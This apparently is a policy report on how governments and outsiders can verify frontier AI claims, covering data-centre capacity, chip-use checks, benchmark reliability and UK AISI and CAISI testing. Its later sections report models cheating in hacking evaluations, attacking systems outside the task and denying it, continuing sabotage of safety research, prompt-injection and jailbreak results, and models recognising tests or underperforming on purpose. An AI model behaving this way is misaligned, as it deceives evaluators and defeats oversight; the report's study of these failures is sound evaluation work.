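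Epoch AI publishes its formulas and sources, so other analysts can check much of this work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI does not explain in detail how to analyse the images. SemiAnalysis, a research firm with a similar model, sells companies access to its model instead of publishing it.

### What official energy surveys collect

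Governments could replace many of these estimates by asking for meter readings. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) began three voluntary pilot surveys in March 2026. It identified 196 companies with data centres in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, and asked each to report on at least one site (EIA, 2026). The questions covered electricity use, energy sources, cooling and servers.

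On November 27, the EIA proposed an annual national survey, Form EIA-872. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that it would cover data centres designed for at least 1 MW of IT power, about a hundredth of the power of one Abilene building. The EIA expects about 1,400 respondents and plans to start in 2027, with questions about the previous year. The notice does not list the questions or specify whether companies must answer. However, according to Senator Warren's office (2026), the agency told two senators in April that it planned a mandatory survey.

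Past experience favours mandatory surveys. When Texas surveyed data centres about their water use, fewer than a third of the companies responded (Martinez, 2026, *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use*). But a mandatory survey can also fail if an agency rushes it. In 2024 the US Energy Information Administration used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency miners, and Kearney reports for Reuters that the agency halted the survey after two companies sued.

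Even a complete survey by the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) would do little to test a particular company's claims. The agency would publish only totals, under a confidentiality law that restricts individual answers to statistical uses. Those totals could show that the industry uses much more or less electricity than outsiders believe, but an AI regulator could not use them to find out how much a single site, such as the Abilene data centre, uses.

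Grid regulators may get more detail on individual sites. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign press reports, describes a federally approved proposal for utilities to report customers that use 50 MW or more to a register of large loads. It also says that Congress passed a bill on December 1 requiring the EIA to add computing sites to its existing Form 861. The register would help check claims about a site's power, but a site that generates all its own electricity, as Colossus 2 did, might not appear in it.

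### What capacity does not show

Capacity sets an upper limit on what a developer could have trained or served. Suppose a company claimed to have trained a model with 10^28 operations in 30 days in one Abilene-sized building. Even at peak speed, the building could perform only about 6.5 × 10^26 operations in that time, so the claimed figure would be at least 15 times too high. If the company claimed 10^26 operations instead, the building's capacity would show only that the claim could be true.

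Epoch AI puts data centres' average power consumption at 60% to 80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. Meter readings would give a more precise figure, but they can't distinguish electricity used for training from electricity used to answer customers, or show which company's model was running. For example, Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI all use the Colossus 2 data centre, and the terms of such arrangements are often secret.

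A low estimate of a company's computing power is weak evidence that it has little. The company may rent chips in buildings that analysts attribute to someone else, or use many small sites. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. The risk of underestimating matters most abroad, where permits may not be public. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, but an estimate for one site does not measure China's total.

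The link between computation and capability also weakens as methods improve. If better training methods cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by two-thirds each year, a site a third the size of Abilene could next year train a model as capable as one trained at Abilene this year. Developers can also train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, or get better results from an existing model by running it longer on each question. A government that tracked only the largest sites would eventually miss capable models trained at smaller ones.

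### Proposals to verify how chips are used

To find out what chips were used for, a government would need evidence from the chips themselves or from inside the data centre. Researchers have proposed several ways to get this evidence, but most are much less developed than satellite analysis.

Checking a chip's location is the method closest to ready. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away but never nearer, so an owner cannot fake a nearby location without extracting the key. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional location software. The method could show that a chip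 sold to a buyer in Singapore is not in Shanghai, which would help enforce export controls. It is too coarse to identify the building a chip is in, and it cannot detect what the chip computes.

Workload checks are meant to show whether chips are training a model or serving users, but they are still being researched. One relatively simple method is to look for patterns in power use and network traffic. Thousands of chips training one model tend to work in sync, while demand from users rises and falls through the day. A developer could add artificial work to disguise a training run, and nobody has shown that such a check would catch a developer determined to hide one.

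A stricter version would make the developer keep a record of each training run, including regular snapshots of the model. An inspector would pick a few stretches of the run at random, repeat the computation from one snapshot and check whether it produces the next. This could show that the recorded run happened. Proving that the record is complete is harder, because the developer could train another model on chips it left out. Rounding can make repeated runs differ slightly, so inspectors would need to accept small mismatches without missing cheating. They would also have to protect the model and its training data from theft. Some current chips can certify what software they are running, but their makers designed this to protect customers' data, not to account for everything a large cluster does.

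Physical inspections need the least new technology. Inspectors could compare serial numbers with sales records, read the electricity meters and look for undeclared chips. They could check a random sample instead of every chip. If 5% of the chips on the owner's list were missing, a random check of 60 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, whether the site held 10,000 chips or 400,000. Inspectors would need a legal right to enter and enough staff with the relevant technical knowledge.

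## Independent tests of released models

The size of a data centre limits what a developer could have trained there, but to learn what a model can do, somebody has to give it tasks and mark the results. Once the model is on sale, anyone with an account and some money can do this without asking the developer. Most testers use benchmarks, and the scores depend on how the tester ran the test as well as on the model.

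### How to repeat a published score

To check a developer's claim that its model got 70% on a set of science questions, an outsider first needs the same model. Developers sell several versions under similar names, often with a setting for how long the model reasons before answering. If anyone can download the model, many companies may host copies, and the copies don't always perform alike. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI ran several such models through different hosts and found that the choice of host affected every model's score. Some hosts cut answers short or returned nothing. In one case the host didn't receive the reasoning setting correctly, so low, medium and high effort all gave the same result.

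The tester then has to match the company's prompt and tools. This matters little on simple tests. Epoch AI tried different prompts and settings with one model on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions, and average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain. It matters much more for agents, which work through a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. Changing only the scaffold changed scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model.

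Resource limits, including memory, have to match too. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one Claude model on the same tasks under six resource limits. The model scored 6 percentage points higher under the most generous limits than under the strictest. Under tight limits, a model that began by installing large software packages could run out of memory before writing any code. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 percentage points unless the setups are documented and match.

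The tester should run the test several times and publish the uncertainty in the results. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and lets readers inspect the full transcripts after they pass a check that blocks bots that collect training data.

### The margin of error

If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

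| Questions | Score | Margin | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | ±9.0 points | 61–79% |
| 198 (the size of GPQA Diamond) | 70% | ±6.4 points | 64–76% |
| 1,000 | 70% | ±2.8 points | 67–73% |

If a rival scores 75%, the margin of error on the difference between the two models' scores is about 12 points with 100 questions and 4 points with 1,000. Only the longer test gives good evidence that the rival is better. Repeated runs reduce the effect of chance on a model's score, but 100 questions are still a small sample of all possible questions. The calculation also assumes that the questions are sound and that the model has not seen the answers.

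Two models with the same score may also be good at different things. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) compared models of similar accuracy on a broad knowledge test and on GPQA. Even among the top performers, pairs disagreed on 16% to 38% of questions. An agency that cares about chemistry therefore needs the chemistry results as well as the total score.

### How closely outside scores match developers' own

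Published scores on simple tests match independent results well. Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own for eight companies' best models, released up to 2025, and found no statistically significant differences. The biggest gap was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Seven of the eight published scores came from the developers, and those seven averaged about one point above Epoch AI's. The comparison rules out large exaggeration on this test, but it would have missed modest exaggeration, since a gap had to reach roughly 4 to 6 points to be significant.

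Some gaps between company and independent scores have been larger. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, while Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%. Epoch AI attributed the difference to test settings, which it could not identify because testers often don't publish them.

The widest disagreements have come from tests where the model can use tools. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post from early 2025, says that OpenAI reported 32% for its o3-mini model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while Epoch AI got 11% with its own scaffold. For the larger o3 model, OpenAI had announced about 25%, and Epoch AI measured about 10% after its release. Epoch AI, quoted in BusinessGhana, said OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold, more computing power or a different selection of problems. The ARC Prize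 Foundation added that the released versions of o3 were smaller than the one it had tested before release, so OpenAI's score may well have been accurate for a version that was never released.

A true score can also be used in an unfair comparison. MindStudio, a software vendor, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps. OpenAI's launch chart compared this score with those of older models tested without the adapter. Using the adapter is defensible if the product normally works that way, but the chart can't show how much of the gain came from the new model rather than the adapter.

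### The main independent measures

Governments that want to follow capability over time need more than one benchmark, because models eventually get nearly everything right on any fixed test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many. Epoch AI uses 59 benchmarks and gives scores for 264 models. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows a curve like this one:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

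Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the available scores, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary and is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

Epoch AI runs 13 of the 59 benchmarks itself and takes 32 from outside leaderboards. It uses scores reported by developers for the other 14, but most of those benchmarks are old and no longer distinguish between the leading models.

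Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record ECI of 174, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later. The exact ranking at the top is usually uncertain. In Epoch AI's data from the summer, Claude Fable 5 led with 162.5, but its 90% interval ran from 159.3 to 165.8 and overlapped those of several rivals. The record had been rising by 14 points a year, so an error of three points equals about two and a half months of progress.

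A single number also hides a model's strengths. Lee split the index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led overall, with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. It scored 170 in mathematics but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering.

METR's time horizons are easier to interpret. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person ten hours. This does not mean that the model works unaided for ten hours or could do any ten-hour job.

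The estimates become very imprecise for strong models. METR (2026) says it had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that the choice of tasks alone often makes an estimate uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it estimated about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. Claude Fable 5.2 scores nearly 20 points higher on the ECI, so the same tasks could give little more than a lower bound for it.

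Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, tests models on a broader mix of work. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index that averages nine tests, with equal weight for office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The company tests every model with the same prompting strategy and scoring rules. Panels of AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mark some of the answers, an arrangement meant to limit bias towards a judge's own model family.

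Claude Fable 5.2 also led this index, with a score of 65, and Artificial Analysis (2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra second. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. An official who asks whether AI can do a task affordably needs those figures as much as the score.

| Measure | What it estimates | Recent result | Main weakness |
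|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | General capability, from 59 benchmarks | 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Arbitrary units; hides differences between subjects |
| METR's time horizon | Length of task a model completes half the time | About 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Too few long tasks for the strongest models |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Average score on nine tests | 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Changes of version break the series; AI judges mark some answers |

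### Three scores that misled

In the first well-known case, Meta advertised a leaderboard rank earned by a different version of Llama 4 from the one it released for download in April 2025. LMArena runs the public leaderboard, on which people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. An experimental version tuned for conversation earned the second place that Meta advertised, while the downloadable version later placed around 32nd. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but many readers missed it. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer. It also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and tightened its own rules. When Epoch AI checked GPQA scores, it found no significant problem with Meta's figure for Llama 4 Maverick, so a developer's numbers can be sound on one test and misleading on another.

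OpenAI's involvement in the FrontierMath benchmark raised doubts about its independence. Epoch AI launched the benchmark in November 2024 without disclosing that OpenAI had paid for it. The funding became public that December, when OpenAI announced o3's score. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about the funding. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, but the agreement was verbal. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke it, but outsiders could not check.

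Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open, and set aside some problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* now states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Disclosure helps readers judge a score, but separate results for the problems OpenAI has not seen would help more.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of them. For more than a year, one of the field's most respected tests had contained many questions for which a correct answer could be marked wrong.

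SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real bug report from a public software project and runs hidden tests on its fix. OpenAI published this set of 500 problems in 2024, after engineers had screened out bad ones from an earlier version, and companies began routinely citing scores on it in product launches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them, such as hidden tests that required a function name the bug report never mentioned.

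Those faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that had never seen the answers would struggle to score above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. With some prompting, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all recite details of certain problems or their fixes. The fixes had been public for years on sites that developers use for training data.

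OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", but Epoch still counts it towards the ECI. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, and withdrew the recommendation. The top score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones, perhaps because their tests were too lax.

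OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both audits, but it sells some of the models that these benchmarks rank. Its audit of SWE-bench Verified also covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it was well suited to finding tests that were too strict but likely to miss ones that were too easy.

### Why scores can be too high or too low

A test is contaminated when its questions or answers end up in a model's training data. The model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out. The usual remedy is a held-out test, whose questions the tester does not share with the developer in advance. Artificial Analysis, for instance, uses 657 private office-automation tasks. But testing a closed model normally means sending the questions to its developer's servers, so even a private test relies on the developer's promise not to keep the questions or train on them.

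Weak elicitation can make a model score lower than it should. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and effort used to bring out a model's best performance, and outsiders often have less time and money for it than the developer. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly for the same models. Anyone who had compared its earlier results with the developers' would have suspected the developers of exaggerating, when they may not have been.

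A model that passes a sound, uncontaminated test can do the task, but a model that fails may still be able to do it. The tester may not have found how to elicit the skill, or the model may have recognised the test and behaved differently. A low score on a dangerous skill is therefore weaker evidence for a government than a high one. A developer that wants to reassure regulators also has little reason to try hard to elicit such a skill.

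### Passing a test and doing useful work

Even a sound benchmark score may not predict useful work. Automated tests check whether code runs as intended, but maintainers also care whether it is readable, fits the project and avoids needless changes. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review AI-written fixes that had passed the benchmark's tests, and reported that many would not be merged. The review covered only 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems, but it shows why a pass rate overstates the share of work a company could use.

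FrontierCode 2.0 tries to measure that share. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, launched it in October 2026 to grade code changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them. In Artificial Analysis's version, a model attempts each of 132 tasks three times. Automated tests check its changes, and an AI judge marks them against a list of quality criteria. Failing any essential check scores zero.

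Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best result in its launch comparison. Models had reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, but the tasks differ, so the gap can't be attributed to stricter marking alone. With 132 tasks, the margin of error on a score near 50% could be as much as 8.5 points. An AI judge may also be wrong about what a maintainer would accept, so it would be worth having maintainers review a random sample of its decisions.

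A more direct approach is to give models an organisation's real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that top Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of its employees. One research organisation is a narrow sample of employers, but a government department could run a similar trial on its own work before accepting a supplier's benchmark scores.

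### Proofs that anyone can check

Mathematics offers the clearest case of a capability claim that anyone can verify. Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or an AI model can write a proof precisely enough for a small program, called the kernel, to check every step. In August 2026 OpenAI released AI-produced solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with machine-checkable proofs. Taylor notes that anyone can download and check them in minutes. They do not need to trust OpenAI, have access to its model or understand how the model found the argument.

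In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe how to check a Lean proof even if its author might cheat. They start with their own trusted statement of the problem. A program called Comparator checks that the submitted proof is of exactly that statement, that nobody has redefined its terms to make it trivial, and that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. It then runs the whole proof through Lean's kernel again. The person checking the proof then has to trust only the kernel, Comparator and the secure environment Comparator runs in. Someone must also confirm that the Lean statement matches what mathematicians meant by the original problem, but that is usually far less work than reading the proof.

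Once a proof passes checking, the theorem is true, but claims about how the AI produced the proof need other evidence. Adamczewski and Bloom draw on a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, who observed that "successes are announced and failures are not". A list of solved problems doesn't show how many others the model attempted, what the attempts cost or how much mathematicians helped.

In July, for example, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, and said that Claude Fable 5 had helped find it. Anyone can check the counterexample by calculation, but that does not show what Claude contributed.

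Assigning credit is harder still, because a new proof may depend heavily on earlier work. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, says that many of those solved by AI were obscure and needed only simple changes to known techniques. He considers a few others, including the unit distance conjecture, a watershed. Lean checks only whether a proof is correct, so experts have to judge how much of it is new.

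A controlled test can show how much a result cost and how much humans helped. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open conjectures in advance and gave five AI models one attempt at each, with no human guidance and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none. Those scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. The budget was also small for problems this difficult.

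Epoch AI reports that 17 of the problems had been solved by October 29, including any solved without AI. It names the model used in its own attempts and links to the proof and full transcript where it has published them. Outsiders can check every theorem in OpenAI's ten results, but only OpenAI has the complete record of what it tried and what it spent.

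## Government testing of models

Outside testers usually have to wait until a model is on sale, but a government can ask the developer for earlier access, sometimes with the model's safeguards switched off. The two best-known government testers are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, a small centre in the US Commerce Department that was renamed CAISSI this autumn. Neither can force a developer to hand over a model, and the American centre stopped publishing its findings in June.

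### What the two institutes do

UK AISI has tested models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 systems and covers hacking, chemistry and biology, the skills a model would need to escape human control, and the strength of companies' safeguards. Some tests are question sets that software marks. In others, agents work through simulated networks, or experts write prompts to get around a model's safeguards. The institute also runs trials with people, including one in which non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with a group that had only the internet.

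The institute found that models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. It also found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. The report covers models released up to October 2025, so these results are well out of date. It shows trends and does not compare named models, so an official could not use it to check a claim about a particular product.

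The institute also passes findings about particular models to their developers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found but none that CAISI found.

CAISI gets models through agreements with their developers. The first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from 2024 and gave the government access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency and did not cover every frontier developer.

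| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department |
| Yearly funding | Roughly $80–90 million | $10–15 million |
| Staff | More than three times CAISI's | Small, but with strong technical talent |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Publication | Trends and selected studies, without details of high-risk tasks | Reports on some models until June 2026 |

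The two published comparisons of CAISI's and UK AISI's funding give different ratios because they count CAISI's money differently, but both imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. Transformer counts CAISI's $10 million from Congress plus half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund, and puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times that total. The Associated Press (AP), in a story ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), counts only the $10 million from Congress and gets a ratio of about eight.

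UK AISI also seems to have more influence than CAISI. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. No US law obliges anyone to listen to CAISI. The administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable this summer. Transformer reports that CAISI appeared to have tested the model a few days before, but that its results seemed to have little effect on the decision.

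Even an influential institute can lose access to models. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released the model in September without giving it to UK AISI, which had never happened before. Only a set of US organisations could use it, and Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access. UK AISI tested an OpenAI model the same week and later received Mythos 5.2 before its release. The gap was short, but it shows that a country without frontier developers depends for access on foreign companies and on the government that regulates them.

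### One evaluation from each

On September 30, 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Anyone can download these models, so the centre did not need DeepSeek's consent. CAISI compared three of them with four American models on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

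The differences in security were much larger. CAISI planted malicious instructions in material that AI agents read while working. Agents built on R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as the American frontier models. When testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

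When DeepSeek released R1-0528 in May 2025, it said the model's performance was approaching that of OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's finding does not contradict this, because its comparison included GPT-5, which came out in August. But CAISI also found that one American model cost 35% less on average to reach a similar level of performance, which complicates DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap.

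The Commerce Department's main mission is economic growth, so it has some incentive to make a foreign rival look bad. Outsiders can rerun the public benchmarks on the same models, which limits how much the department could skew the results, but they can't rerun the private benchmarks.

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examines cheating in the institute's hacking tests. In these tests, a model must find a hidden string of characters in a simulated network while following set rules. The institute had an AI monitor read each model's reasoning and actions and flag any step that broke the rules or went outside the task. Staff checked the monitor against cheating they had found themselves, and they treat its count as a minimum.

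Every model in the analysis sometimes tried to cheat. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked computers that were not part of the exercise. More capable models did not cheat more often, which UK AISI takes as a sign that the details of training matter. In one test that was impossible to solve because of a setup mistake, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's systems, and set off a security alert.

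When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. A government that relied on automatic scores could therefore credit a model with a skill when the model had only found a way round the test. UK AISI reads transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, but it warns that faster releases may leave testers too little time to do this.

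The institute also depended on what developers let it see. It lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it left both out of its analysis of how models reason about cheating.

Another UK AISI evaluation gives results by model, which an official can compare with the developer's system card. It tested whether Claude models would sabotage AI safety research. None did so unprompted. When sabotage was already under way, Mythos Preview continued it 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7.

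### The American centre in 2026

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to that company. Chris Fall replaced him.

In May CAISI's role seemed to be growing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* describes new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the government evaluate models before and after release. The Commerce Department had also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, but without a list, outsiders could not tell which models it had tested, for how long or with what result. Later that month the department removed the details of the three new agreements from its website without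 explanation.

On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, developers can volunteer to give the government access to models for up to 30 days before the models go to "other trusted partners", which are organisations that get a model early, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Many summaries incorrectly describe this as a government review of up to 30 days before a model's public release.

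A developer might plan to give a model to selected banks and power companies on July 31 and to sell it to everyone from September 15. The review could start on July 1 and would cover the 30 days before the banks and power companies get the model. It would end more than six weeks before the public release. Thirty days is the maximum, so a two-day review would also fit the text. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that an earlier draft had a 90-day window.

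Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The Commerce Department is only consulted, through NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI. Because the threshold depends on hacking, a model unusually good at biology but ordinary at hacking would fall outside the scheme. The order also rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence. The Congressional Research Service warns of further gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks.

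A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. The order's text does not require this pause. According to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal report, CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies, and some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

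Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected on June 26. In a letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he asked the White House to let CAISI continue its work and publish its research "to the extent possible". He praised the centre for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones, and cited its evaluations of DeepSeek, including one from that May.

Fall resigned in July after three months, according to *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework that the order called for. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework as a set of cybersecurity assessments, completed on time. The White House did not release the document or say what measures it would use or when companies would start using it, according to *White House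 finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI's reports had stopped.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes an order Trump signed on September 29 that replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence". By mid-October CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Cairncross was one of the officials who had told the centre to stop publishing.

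On November 8 the AP, citing two former government officials, reported that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. The centre still had no permanent leader, and the head of NIST was its acting director.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre money and attention. Both could be right. CAISI had little influence over the export controls on Mythos, and officials inside the White House might have had more. But the centre has lost control over publication, one of the four things that determine whether a check is independent, and moving closer to the people who took that control away makes the centre less likely to regain it. Bills before Congress would give the centre more money and a stronger legal basis.

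### What a secret result can verify

There are good reasons to keep some results secret. According to the Journal's reporting, the instruction to CAISI came amid concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A detailed report on such a model could show attackers what it is good at and which safeguards fail. It could also contaminate the test if it included the questions. Companies may share more if they know their secrets are safe, and the order promises them protection for confidential information and intellectual property. (Secrecy carries a security risk of its own. The Congressional Research Service points out that a government store of sensitive details about models would be a tempting target for hackers.)

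Budd argues that published findings help other researchers build on the work and help businesses avoid insecure models. Publication also makes mistakes easier to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch errors. This is a serious weakness, because the errors in FrontierMath lasted for more than a year even though outsiders could examine its results, and a classified test could have similar faults for much longer.

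The AP contrasts AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars and share the data with the public. Unlike crash-test results, some AI test results could help people cause the harm being tested for. But keeping reports like the ones Budd cites secret would protect little, because they were about DeepSeek's models, which attackers can already download and test. The case for secrecy is much stronger for a detailed account of how an unreleased model breaks into networks. UK AISI already makes roughly this distinction when it publishes results but withholds the details of high-risk tasks.

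How well a secret test lets legislators check a developer's claim depends on what they are told. Suppose a developer tells Congress that its new model cannot carry out a cyberattack alone, and a classified test finds that it can. A committee that receives a classified briefing learns that the claim is false and can act on it, but its members can't cite the result in public debate or ask their own experts whether the test was sound. A legislator who hears only that the government has tested the model learns nothing about the claim, because that statement would be true whatever the test found.

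A short public notice after each test would fix much of this. It could include the model, the test dates, whether the safeguards were on, how much of the model's reasoning the testers saw, which of the developer's claims they tested, and whether the results supported them. Little of this information would help an attacker. Where even the result is too sensitive to publish, a committee could at least use the notice to decide what to ask for in private.

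### When a model suspects a test

A model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, affects public and secret tests alike, so publication would not solve the problem. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways it can mislead testers. A model may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, or it may act more safely and cooperatively than it would in real use.

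UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of runs, whether it was being evaluated. This doesn't mean the model believed it was being evaluated or acted on that belief, but only the other 4% of runs show what it does when the possibility doesn't come up.

If a tester runs a model n times and sees no misconduct, the highest rate of misconduct that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is:

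upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model shows no misbehavior in 1,000 test runs, the 95% upper limit on its rate of misbehavior is about 0.3%. If the model wrote in 96% of those runs that it might be in a test, excluding them leaves only 40 runs and raises the limit to about 7%. The real limit could be higher, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

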